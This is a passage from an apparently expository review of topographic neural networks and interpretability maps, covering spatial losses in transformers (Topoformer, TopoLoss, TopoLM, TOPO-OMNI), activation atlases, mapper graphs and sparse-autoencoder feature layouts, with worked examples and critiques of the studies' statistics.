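Even when the grid is fixed in advance, the layout can depend on the training objective. Sander and Hasson (2026), in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two task objectives and got similar accuracy but different layouts. The layout's orientation is also arbitrary if the spatial loss depends only on distances, because rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement doesn't change the loss. The region for faces might be at the top left of one map and the bottom right of another,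 so two networks on the same kind of grid can't be compared position by position.

Newer loss functions may reduce accuracy less, as Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) report for theirs in *TopoNets*. But the neurons in a more orderly grid aren't necessarily simpler. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* found no change in how monosemantic the neurons were.

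The neuron-swapping step of brain-inspired modular training could be applied to a finished network, without further gradient descent, to lay out its neurons so that connections are shorter. This would not change what the network does. The picture would probably be much less clear than those of Liu and colleagues, because an ordinarily trained network has many connections in every direction, and no order of its neurons can make them all short.

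## Training transformers with neurons placed on a grid

Most language models and many recent image classifiers are *transformers* rather than convolutional networks. Researchers have adapted spatial losses to transformers and also tried rewiring them so that units at nearby positions share inputs or outputs.

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as word fragments or small image patches, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. *Attention* moves information between tokens, and then a *feed-forward block* processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's list, which is a running total called the *residual stream*.

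### Which parts can have positions

In attention, the network turns each token's list into three lists, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To set how much one token takes from another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A step called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the network uses these shares to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix. Most transformers do this several times in parallel, in separate *heads*.

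The feed-forward block has a hidden layer with an activation function, so its neurons are like those described in earlier sections. Nordfors studied neurons of this kind, as did Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

Queries, keys and values have no activation function. In basic attention, applying the same rotation to all the queries and keys leaves every score unchanged, because rotation preserves dot products. A single entry of a key therefore responds to something as arbitrary as the entry's place in the list. Much the same is true of the residual stream. Researchers can still give these entries positions on the grid, and a spatial loss then favours some rotations over others, but the resulting map is only one of many equivalent descriptions of the layer.

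### Topoformer: pooling nearby queries

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024) places the entries of the queries, keys, values and attention outputs on square grids. It uses a single head because separate heads would have no positions relative to each other. It also makes two changes to attention.

*Spatial querying* matches each entry of a key with the sum of several nearby query entries instead of just one. The formula for attention becomes

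softmax(QMKᵀ/√*d*) VW

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of a key and W is the output matrix. M is a table of zeros and ones, and each of its columns picks out the query entries that go with one key entry. Without M, this is the ordinary formula.

Suppose one token's query is (1, 2, 0) and another's key is (3, 1, 2). Ordinary attention gives a score of 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. If M replaces the query's entries with the sums of entries 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, the query becomes (3, 2, 1) and the score is 9 + 2 + 2 = 13.

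Neighbours probably become alike because of gradient descent. On a large grid, neighbouring query entries belong to mostly the same pools, so training gives them mostly the same corrections. Pooling doesn't by itself force them to be alike, since in this example a network could use different keys to produce any scores it could have produced without pooling.

*Spatial reweighting* changes the output matrix so that each output depends only on values near its own position. Binhuraib and colleagues found that this needed large positive weights to work well, so they made all the initial weights positive and ten times their usual size. Some of the resulting smoothness may not come from training. Neighbouring outputs add up mostly the same values with positive weights, so they would be correlated even if the values were random. An untrained Topoformer would show how much of the smoothness this explains.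 The paper's control network can't show this because it lacks both changes.

The first test used a one-layer network, with 400 entries in each grid, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With spatial querying alone, smooth maps appeared only in the queries and keys. Adding spatial reweighting produced them in the values and outputs too. Larger spatial querying pools lowered accuracy and made the maps less organised, but the size of the reweighting neighbourhoods had little effect on either.

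Binhuraib and colleagues then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. To measure its organisation, they calculated the correlation between each pair of units' responses to 300 sentences. They ranked the pairs once by how different their responses were and once by how far apart the units were, then correlated the two rankings. The result is 1 if responses always become less alike with distance, and 0 if there is no relation.

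Here is an example with three units on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 3:

| Pair | Distance | Rank by distance | Correlation of responses | Rank by unlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 0.5. Correlations of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 would give the same result, so it measures how consistently similarity falls with distance, but not whether neighbours are similar.

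Binhuraib and colleagues calculated the statistic for nine maximum distances and averaged the results, because similar units can also occur far apart. The average was above zero in every layer, highest for queries and keys, and lowest for values.

They also compared responses to contrasting sets of sentences. The keys in the last layer showed clear patches for animate and inanimate subjects, concrete and abstract ones, and visual and motor ones, but only weak patches for grammatical errors. But overall activity was nearly the same for animate and inanimate sentences, and the patches showed only small deviations from it. A simple classifier could distinguish the sentences about as well from the control network's activations as from the Topoformer's, so the Topoformer mainly made the difference easier to see.

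### TopoLoss: weights that survive blurring

Deb and colleagues developed a spatial loss, *TopoLoss*, for their TopoNets. It acts on the weights and does not change the wiring. For language models, they applied it to the hidden neurons of every feed-forward block. They arranged these neurons in a rectangle as close to a square as possible. Each input to the layer has one weight for each neuron, so its weights form an image on this rectangle.

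The method shrinks each picture to a third of its height and width and enlarges it again, which blurs it. The loss is

−(the average cosine similarity between each picture and its blurred version)

and training adds it to the task loss, multiplied by a strength *τ*. Smooth pictures hardly change when blurred, so they have the lowest loss.

For example, we can replace each group of three weights in a row of six with the group's average. The row (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) stays the same, so its similarity to the original is 1 and its loss is −1. The row (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) becomes three values of 0.33 and three of −0.33, so its similarity is 0.33 and its loss is −0.33.

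Unlike Truong and Hasson's loss on weights, this one doesn't fall if all the weights simply shrink.

Deb and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, GPT-Neo and NanoGPT, with about 125 million parameters each, as well as a vision transformer and convolutional networks. To measure smoothness, they plotted the correlation between units against distance and subtracted the lowest correlation on the curve from the highest. Most of their language models scored higher than the Topoformer. The score doesn't depend on the distance at which the correlation is highest, so a grid with regular stripes, where similar units are two steps apart, could also score well.

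The maps of GPT-Neo showed groups of neurons that differ in how far back earlier words affect their activations. Some had short windows, where the influence of earlier words drops quickly, others had longer windows, and a third group fitted neither description. This is a good use of a map, because the loss does not measure the length of these windows.

TopoLoss also makes a network's activity simpler. Deb and colleagues measured its *effective dimensionality*, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that make up the activity. If the strengths of the patterns are *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, it is

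(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective dimensionality of 16/4 = 4, while strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52 ≈ 1.9. In both vision and language models, smoother networks had lower effective dimensionality, but effective dimensionality was not significantly related to accuracy.

Neighbouring neurons become partly redundant, so the map is tidier in part because there are fewer independent patterns to show. Deb and colleagues used this redundancy to store a coarser version of the smooth layers. This reduced GPT-Neo from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters with little loss of performance, especially in the smoothest networks.

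### TopoLM: similarity that falls with distance

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applied a loss based on activations to a language model similar to GPT-2 small. The model has 12 blocks with 16 attention heads each and was trained on 10 billion tokens of text. Each attention layer and feed-forward block has 784 outputs, arranged on a 28 by 28 grid.

The loss for each grid is

½ × (1 − the correlation between **r** and **d**)

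where **r** lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and **d** lists 1 divided by the distance between them. The loss is 0 if similarity follows **d** perfectly and 1 if it does the opposite. Distance here is the larger of the horizontal and vertical steps, so diagonal neighbours are also at distance 1.

Suppose again that A and B have a similarity of 0.9 and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The loss is 0.25 in the order A B C and 1 in the order A C B. Similarities of 0.09 and 0.01 would give the same losses. Unlike Poli and colleagues' loss, this one doesn't require neighbours to reach a particular similarity.

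To save time, Rathi and colleagues calculated the loss on only five randomly chosen neighbourhoods of each grid, each extending five steps in every direction. They multiplied each grid's loss by 2.5 before adding it to the task loss. Lower multipliers produced too little organisation, and higher ones harmed the model's performance.

They also shuffled the positions separately for each grid, because when all the grids used the same positions, the network satisfied the loss by repeating one spatial pattern throughout. This was possible because every layer adds its outputs to the same residual stream, so a pattern can pass from one layer to the next. The resulting maps looked well organised, but most of them were copies. Finding the same regions in every layer of such a network is therefore not enough to show that the layers do similar work, since the regions may have been copied in this way.

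Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with *Moran's I*, a statistic from geography. For each unit, they calculated how differently it responded to verbs and nouns. If *xᵢ* is this value for unit *i* and *x̄* is the average over all *N* units, then

*I* = (*N*/*W*) × (the sum of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*xⱼ* − *x̄*) over all neighbours *i* and *j*) / (the sum of (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² over all units)

where *W* is the number of neighbouring pairs, counting each pair in both directions. For a row of ten units, five with a value of 1 followed by five with −1, eight of the nine pairs of neighbours match, so *I* is (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78. If the values alternate, it is −1. Random arrangements give values close to 0.

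TopoLM scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same network without the spatial loss. Rathi and colleagues also blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which can't record single neurons. Blurring raised TopoLM's score to 0.81, but it also raised the ordinary network's to 0.60. Blurring alone therefore made a network with arbitrary neuron positions look more organised than TopoLM did before blurring.

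### TOPO-OMNI: one sheet for the whole network

TopoLM has a separate map for each set of outputs, so there is no meaningful distance between units in different layers. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead puts all the layers on one sheet. Its network, TOPO-OMNI, is a modified version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that processes images, sound and text. The method has four steps:

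1. After each layer, multiply the activations by a square matrix to get the values of the units on that layer's part of the sheet. At the start of training, this matrix leaves the activations almost unchanged.
2. Multiply the result by a matrix that reverses the first one, and pass it on to the next layer.
3. Join the layers' parts into one sheet, with the 32 vision layers next to the 32 audio layers and the 36 language layers above them.
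4. Train the network with the task loss plus 20 times a spatial loss like TopoLM's, calculated on 100 random neighbourhoods that can cross the borders between layers and between vision, sound and language.

The task was to reproduce the original model's own captions for 4,364 videos, which discouraged the network from changing its behaviour.

Each unit on the sheet is a mixture of the layer's original activations, as in descrambling, so the map doesn't show where the original neurons are. The matrices that do this mixing are each followed by their reverse, so training could in principle produce a smooth map by changing only these matrices, without changing what the network computes.

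To find specialised regions, the paper uses tests from brain research. For example, it compares each unit's responses to videos of faces and objects, and looks for clusters of face-selective units. It finds regions for faces, scenes, speech and several other categories. The face region's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of a face-selective area in the human brain. But a version of the model trained without the spatial loss matched human responses about equally well, so the loss mainly affected where the units were.

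### What the positions cost

The language tests in the table include GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and BLiMP, in which a model has to pick the grammatically acceptable sentence in each pair. OmniBench consists of questions that combine images, sound and text. Each ordinary version in the table is the closest available match without neuron positions.

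| Network | Test | Ordinary version | With positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topoformer, 1 layer | Film reviews | 83% | 81% with spatial querying, 75% with both changes |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 65 | 68 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 76% | 71% |
| TOPO-OMNI | OmniBench | 43.7% | 43.8% |

The Topoformer's full drop in GLUE score is slightly larger than the table shows, because the model is also limited to a single attention head. An ordinary network with several heads scored 78.1.

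Guessing would give 50 per cent on BLiMP, so TopoLM lost about a fifth of the ordinary network's advantage over chance. It was also worse at predicting new text. Its loss was 3.075, compared with the ordinary network's 2.966, so it typically gave the correct next token about 10 per cent less probability. Rathi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as virtually nil, which seems too generous. They suggest that TopoLM did better on GLUE because the spatial loss prevents overfitting.

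Deb and colleagues found that TopoLoss left GPT-Neo's BLiMP score about the same and NanoGPT's close to that of the ordinary version. They also applied TopoLoss and the loss used by Margalit and colleagues in the same eight places in a convolutional network. Accuracy fell by 3 per cent with TopoLoss and 6 per cent with the other loss. At TopoLoss's highest setting, however, accuracy in that type of network fell by 25 per cent.

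TOPO-OMNI's result is the least surprising, since its matrices let the map change without affecting the network and it was trained to behave as before. It is also the only one of these language models with billions of parameters. The others are tiny by 2026 standards, so their results are weak evidence about how training a large model on a grid from the start would affect its performance.

### Patching the most active units

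A tidy map would be more useful if its regions also did particular jobs in the network. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether they do in a 12-block vision transformer trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. The units are the outputs of the attention layers, placed on a 16 by 24 sheet.

The paper calls its spatial loss TopoLoss, but the formula it gives isn't the one Deb and colleagues used. It is

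*α* × the sum of ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖² over all adjacent units *i* and *j*

where **w** is a unit's list of incoming weights and *α* is the strength of the loss. Unlike the original, this loss falls if the weights simply shrink, so the results may not apply to TopoNets.

The experiment compares networks with *α* set to 0, 0.1 and 1, three of each, trained from different random starts. The strongest setting lowered average accuracy from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent.

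The test uses *activation patching*, which copies activations from one input into the network while it processes another. To find out whether certain units matter for recognising cats, for example, one would:

1. Show the network a cat and save the units' activations.
2. Show it a car and note its score for "cat".
3. Show it the car again, but replace the units' activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much the score for "cat" has changed.

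Silencing shows whether the network needs a set of units. Patching shows whether their activations are enough to move the output towards another answer.

For each of 20 classes, the paper compares the effect of patching the 16 units that responded most strongly to the class with the effect of patching 16 random units. If patching the top units changed the score by 1.4 and patching random units changed it by 0.5, the ratio of the two effects would be 2.8.

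| Strength of the spatial loss | Average patching ratio | Average distance between top units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

The ratio is above 1 even without the spatial loss. This is expected because the top units respond strongly to the class, so patching them tends to change more of the activity than patching random units. The main result is that the ratio rises to 2.79 with the strongest spatial loss. This could mean that the top units have more effect, that random units have less, or both, so interpreting the rise requires the absolute effects.

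The top units, which the paper calls topographic clusters, were chosen by activation rather than position. At the strongest setting, they were 6.1 per cent closer together than in the ordinary network. Random units would be 10.62 apart on average, so the top units were still spread over almost the whole sheet. Units in a 4 by 4 block would be only 2.1 apart on average. The experiment therefore shows that the most active units had a larger relative effect, but not that a compact region did.

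A smaller network with four layers never had a ratio above 1.42. It differed in width, accuracy and training time as well as depth, and only one copy was trained at each strength, so the reason isn't clear.

### Sixty measurements from three networks

The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as a separate sample. With one result for each of the three random starts, the comparison between *α* = 0 and *α* = 1 gives *p* = 0.082. If the spatial loss had no effect, a difference at least this clear would occur about one time in twelve. The paper then treats each of the 20 classes in each of the three starts as a separate sample, which gives 60 samples and a *p* below 0.0001.

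The second figure is too optimistic because the experiment is meant to test whether training with the spatial loss changes the ratio, and the 20 results from one network all come from the same training run. If that run happened to produce unusually influential top units, many of the network's classes could have high ratios. Testing more classes gives a better estimate for those three networks, but it reveals little about how much a fourth would differ.

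The first figure has the opposite problem, because a difference is very hard to detect with only three pairs of networks. The average difference has to be about 4.3 times its standard error to reach the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, compared with about 2 times for 60 independent samples. The paper describes the test on three starts as underpowered.

The effect is probably real, since the average ratio rose with the strength of the loss and all three networks at the strongest setting had high average ratios (2.53, 2.89 and 2.97). But its size is uncertain, because for a single class the same three networks had ratios of 3.77, 2.36 and 2.22, so the network with the lowest average had the highest ratio. Testing ten or more networks at each strength would be much more informative than adding classes. The result for distance has the same weakness, because its *p* value of 0.0005 also treats the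 60 combinations as independent.

### Individual units stayed mixed

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* also measured how selective each unit was, using

(*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

where *H* is the *entropy* of the unit's activity across classes, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread, and *H*max is its highest possible value. A unit that responds only to one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 100 classes scores 0. Responding equally to ten classes gives 0.5.

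The average score was 0.234 without the spatial loss and 0.236 with the strongest one, which is not a significant change. A unit that responds equally to 34 classes would have about the same score. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26 to 0.78 per cent, but in a layer of 384 units that is an increase from one unit to three.

The paper acknowledges that this measure would miss some units with a simple role. A unit that responds only to stripes, for example, would seem to mix zebras, tigers and deckchairs. The choice of units also matters. Attention outputs have no activation function, so there is less reason to expect each one to represent a single thing than there is for a feed-forward neuron.

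The paper also examines the activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of learned features. It reports that the number of active features fell by 11 per cent, from 1,274 to 1,134, and interprets this as a sign of less mixing. It notes that lower accuracy may explain part of the drop. A more basic problem is that neither number fits the paper's description of the autoencoder, which allows only 32 active features at a time.

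According to the paper, the spatial loss makes groups of units more coherent in a way that measures of single units can't detect. This is possible, since a group can have a clear role even if its members don't. But a high patching ratio shows only that a group has a strong effect on the output, not what the group detects or whether it is easier for a person to understand.

### Does a tidy region explain anything?

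A spatial loss rewards similarity between neighbouring neurons, so smooth maps are evidence that training reduced this loss, but not that the computations for the task are themselves organised into regions.

Smoothness can also make noise look like convincing regions. If neighbouring units are correlated, a chance difference between two groups of inputs affects them all in the same way and appears as a patch. Rathi and colleagues saw this when they tested the 16-layer Topoformer on verbs and nouns. For one set of words, its Moran's I was about 0.6, higher than TopoLM's 0.48 in the earlier test, although no unit responded significantly differently to verbs and nouns. They suggest the test found no selective units because the Topoformer's maps cover only attention, which mainly tracks relations between words, and the test used isolated words.

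The contents of a map can still be informative. TopoLM's clustering for verbs and nouns was 0.80 for concrete words, such as "knit" and "goose", but only 0.23 for abstract ones, such as "heal" and "clue". The ordinary network scored about 0.1 for both. Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM only on text, and its loss doesn't distinguish concrete words from abstract ones, so the difference must come from what the network learned about the words.

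The strongest evidence that regions have a function comes from experiments on TOPO-OMNI in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. The experiments used the difference between the network's average activity for faces and its average activity for other categories. Adding this difference to 15 per cent of the face-selective units made the network report faces in nearly every video. Subtracting it from the top 10 per cent nearly eliminated face recognition but left the recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. The paper concludes that the regions are "not epiphenomenal" (not just a side effect).

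These experiments show that the face-selective units matter, but not that their location does. The paper acknowledges that researchers can find and silence selective units in ordinary networks too. It argues that a spatial loss gathers these units into compact regions that can be targeted as a whole, as brain researchers do when they stimulate part of the cortex. This is an advantage in a brain, where an electrode affects everything around it. In an artificial network, software can change any set of units equally easily, however scattered they are.

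A better test would patch a compact block of units chosen by position, then compare the effect with that of patching equally selective units scattered across the sheet. If the effects were the same, selectivity would explain the result and position would only be a convenient way to choose units. If the block had a larger or more specific effect, that would be a good reason to treat it as a working part of the network. This test would not require training new networks.

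### Models of the brain and readable networks

Much of this research aims to explain why the brain has specialised regions, rather than to make networks easier to understand. Three of the four methods come from papers that compare their networks with brain recordings of people reading or listening to language. TOPO-OMNI's map was used to look for unknown regions in the human brain, and the candidates included areas that respond to animals and to natural landscapes.

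A good result for a brain model may be irrelevant or even unhelpful to someone who wants to read a network. Resembling the human cortex is no advantage if nobody can interpret the regions. Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that the main dimensions of their maps were hard to interpret, in both the Topoformer and the brain, and that single units were still involved in several concepts. Similarly, TopoLM's blurred score of 0.81 is the relevant one for comparing it with a brain scan, because the scanner blurs too. For someone studying the network itself, the unblurred score of 0.48 is the relevant one, because they have access to every unit.

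## Mapping inputs or learned features instead of neurons

The maps described so far give each neuron a position. A map can instead give each input, such as a photograph, a position, so that the order of the neurons makes no difference.

Suppose a layer of three neurons has activations (3, 0, 4) for one photograph and (1, 2, 3) for another. The differences are 2, −2 and 1, and their squares add up to 9, so the distance between the photographs is 3. Moving the third neuron to the front changes the lists to (4, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 2). The differences are now 1, 2 and −2, and the distance is still 3. A layout based on such distances therefore doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

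Rotating the activation space doesn't change these distances either, so a map of inputs also works for a transformer's residual stream, where single entries mean little. But the distances still depend on the neurons' arbitrary scaling.

### Activation atlases

A plot with one dot per photograph shows which photographs the network treats alike, but not what they have in common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the dots with images. They used InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and made an atlas of each layer in four steps:

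1. Run a million photographs through the network. For each one, record the activations of all the layer's channels at one randomly chosen position.
2. Use UMAP to place these lists of activations on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. For each average, adjust an artificial image step by step until it produces similar activations, and draw it in the cell.

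In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Lettering and people are on the other side.

The atlas also led to predictions about the network's mistakes. When Carter and colleagues compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about 40 per cent of the network's answers changed to the predicted class. These tests are better evidence than a tidy picture because the predictions could have failed. However, Carter and colleagues chose the patches by hand, and they note that many pairs of classes don't reveal such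 a weakness.

The averaging step can produce misleading images. If UMAP places activations of (8, 0) and (0, 8) in the same cell, their average is (4, 4), which neither photograph produced. The image for that cell may show something the network never responds to. Clustering the original activations would reduce this risk, but Carter and colleagues tried it and found the images harder to interpret.

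An atlas also shows only what occurs in the chosen photographs, and its appearance depends on the UMAP settings and grid size. As with neuron maps, the same position in two layers' atlases doesn't mean the same thing.

### Branches and loops

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, avoided averaging over areas of a flat map by finding clusters in the original activations and drawing the links between them. They recorded InceptionV1's activations for 300,000 photographs, again at one position in each, and built a *mapper graph*:

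1. Calculate the length of each list of activations, in the same sense as for cosine similarity.
2. Divide the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, find clusters of lists that are close together.
4. Draw each cluster as a dot, and link two dots if their clusters have any lists in common.

The overlap makes the links possible. If one interval runs from 0 to 10 and the next from 7 to 17, a list with a length of 8 belongs to both, so it can be in one cluster from each interval, which links the two clusters. Only the links carry information, so the dots can go wherever makes the drawing clearest.

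A chain of clusters branches where activations of one length form a single cluster but those of a slightly different length form two. In a middle layer, one branch contained animal legs and the other human faces. The cluster where they met included photographs of rugby players and elephants, which showed both legs and faces, and photographs of wigs, which also showed faces. A loop appears where two chains of clusters separate and later rejoin. One loop of six clusters seemed to show different parts of the same kinds of animal, including fur, ears, eyes and noses.

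t-SNE and UMAP scattered the activations from the leg and face branches over the whole plot. To check that the branches were real, Rathore and colleagues applied PCA to about 86,000 activations from the same part of the space. The ones from the branches formed clusters separate from the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method had already selected activations that were close together. It would be more convincing if the same branches appeared in all six versions of the graph that Rathore and colleagues provide for each layer, which use different overlaps and clustering settings.

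Atlases and mapper graphs, like the self-organising maps of activation patterns, do not show which neurons are active. One can look up the average activations behind an image or dot and list the strongest neurons, but the same neurons may be just as active elsewhere on the map. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas hides how the network combines neurons into these patterns. Someone who wants to silence or remove a neuron needs a different kind of map.

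### Neurons that belong in several places

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for maps of neurons, because each neuron can have only one position. Here are three invented neurons and their average activations for three groups of photographs:

| Neuron | Balls | Sharks | Birds | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | (4, −2, −2) |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | (−2, 4, −2) |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 | (2, 2, −4) |

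Neuron C has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to both A and B, while A and B have a similarity of −0.5 to each other. C can go between the other two if there are only three groups, but with a hundred, neurons for other things will probably occupy the space between balls and sharks, and C will end up among neurons it has little in common with. Placing C in the ball region instead would make it a stray red dot on the map for sharks.

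Changing the layout can't stop single neurons from responding to a mix of unrelated features, and training the neurons on a grid doesn't either. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* found that single units were just as mixed with this training as without it. The remaining options are to map something other than neurons or to train the network so that each neuron has a simpler role.

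### Learned features also need a layout

A map can instead show the learned *features* of a sparse autoencoder. There are usually more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time, which encourages each one to represent a single thing. Each feature has a direction in the activation space. To reconstruct the activations, the autoencoder multiplies each active feature's value by its direction and adds the results. For example, features with values of 2 and 3 and directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give (2, 3, 5).

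The sum of the features is the same in any order, so they have no meaningful order either. They also make the layout problem larger. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes the activity of genes in a cell. Each of its layers outputs 1,152 numbers for each gene, and Kendiukhov's autoencoders turned these into 4,608 features, of which only 32 could be active at once.

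Kendiukhov first used UMAP to place the features by their directions and got "structureless point clouds". The autoencoder had made almost all the directions nearly perpendicular, so hardly any feature had close neighbours. Kendiukhov then linked features that were active together more often than expected by chance, using

log₂(how often both are active / how often both would be active by chance)

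If two features are each active for 1 per cent of the genes, they should both be active for 0.01 per cent by chance. If they are actually both active for 0.08 per cent, the ratio is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3.

A clustering algorithm found between six and twelve groups of features in each layer, such as features for the cell cycle or the immune system. When Kendiukhov drew the links as springs, each group formed its own region. This is mostly expected, because the same links determined both the groups and the positions. A layout based on annotations from biological databases is better evidence, and Kendiukhov reports that it supported the groups. But the groups are so broad that knowing which one a feature belongs to reveals little about that feature. Kendiukhov acknowledges that with so few groups covering at least 96 per cent of the features, two features would almost inevitably share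 one.

The directions are sometimes more informative. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that features often active in the same documents also tended to have similar directions. They formed what the paper calls lobes, including one for code and mathematics. The paper tested this against the hypothesis that features active together are spread evenly through the space. Kendiukhov's result doesn't contradict this, because the models are different, and a tendency can be statistically clear but too weak to see on a map. In Geneformer, features from the same group did have more similar directions, but only by 0.075 standard deviations.

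### How researchers have tested feature maps

Some feature maps have not been formally tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP to map features from models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, and describes the maps as mainly exploratory. It also compares the maps of models trained on different data. UMAP layouts can vary between runs, so this comparison needs a baseline, such as a second layout of the same features.

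*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows only the features related to concepts the user picks. It displays a UMAP plot next to a graph similar to TopoAct's. To build the graph, it covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a dot and links balls that share features. It shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features.

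In one example, the graph kept three features for music albums together, although UMAP had misrepresented how close two of them were. In another, a ball with features for sugar, honey and bees connected food to animals. These examples show what the graph can reveal, but we would need to compare neighbour recall for both pictures to know how often the graph is more accurate than UMAP.

The tool also depends on automatically written descriptions to find the features for each concept. A search for "fox" consistently returned features for Fox News, which could then appear on a map of animals. Yan and colleagues also point out that many features are polysemantic or of low quality.

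*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) checks its map against chapter and subchapter labels that weren't used to arrange it. The paper builds one graph from what occurs together in the sentences of a textbook, and colours it by feature activation for each chapter. The positions stay the same, so differences between the pictures can't come from the layout. Chapters occupied recognisable areas, and so did the four subchapters on breathing. However, chapters also differ in vocabulary, so a map based on word counts might show the same areas. Comparing the two maps would show what the features add.

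### When one feature is only part of a concept

Features can also be the wrong things to map. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Each feature covered one arc, whether the autoencoder had 4, 8 or 24 features. A map of the 24 features would have six times as many dots as a map of the 4, for the same data. The number of dots in a region therefore doesn't show how many concepts the network represents there.

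A good layout would at least put these arcs in a ring. Years are harder to arrange. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that most of the autoencoders it tested had some features that were active for years with the same last digit and others that identified the decade. A feature for years ending in 5 belongs near 1985, 1995 and 2005, so, like a polysemantic neuron, it has no single correct position on a timeline. The paper concludes that only the whole group of features for a concept has geometric meaning.

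### Grouping features instead of placing them

One can group related features without giving them positions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures, for pairs of features, how much knowing whether one is active reveals about the other. It then links the top 1 per cent of pairs and finds 814 densely linked groups of at least four features. The paper fixed the groups before using them to study other data, so they couldn't be adjusted to fit the results.

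*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) groups features into *parcels*, a term from brain mapping. It uses features because single neurons are often polysemantic. Its main example is Gemma2-2B, a language model whose autoencoders have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, about 426,000 in total.

The method records how active each feature is in the sentences of the answers to many test questions. It discards features that are active in less than 3 per cent of the sentences, along with those that respond too evenly. It then puts features with similar responses in the same parcel. The cost of assigning a feature to a parcel is

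1 − cosine similarity + 0.01 × average distance in layers

where the similarity is between the feature and the parcel's average. If the feature is in layer 5 and the whole parcel is in layer 15, the second part adds 0.1. Parcels can therefore span several layers, but they tend to contain features from nearby ones. One parcel, for recognising contradictions, has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

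Sun and colleagues tried numbers of parcels from 10 to 300 and chose 270, partly because of a language model's ratings of the parcels' descriptions. They acknowledge that these ratings aren't an independent test of the result.

They then tested the parcels in several ways:

- The texts that most strongly activated a parcel had an average similarity of 0.64 to each other and 0.43 to other parcels' texts. This is partly guaranteed, because the method groups features that respond to the same sentences.
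- Descriptions of the parcels predicted which new examples would activate them most. They did this better than descriptions of random groups or of groups based on neurons.
- Changing a parcel's activity tended to change the model's output in the way its description suggested.
- Matched parcels in different language models had more similar activity than random ones.

The comparison with groups of neurons is the most direct support for using features, but it applies only to the features the method kept. This atlas leaves out features that are active in 1 per cent of sentences, even though they may have very specific roles.

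Sun and colleagues describe parcels as "non-spatial", unlike regions of the brain. A picture of how the parcels relate to one another would still need a layout, but 270 parcels are much easier to arrange than 426,000 features.

### Training neurons to respond to one region of the data

Another approach is to make the neurons easier to describe. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a training loss called COH, which encourages each neuron to respond to inputs that are close together and doesn't require the neurons to have positions on a grid.

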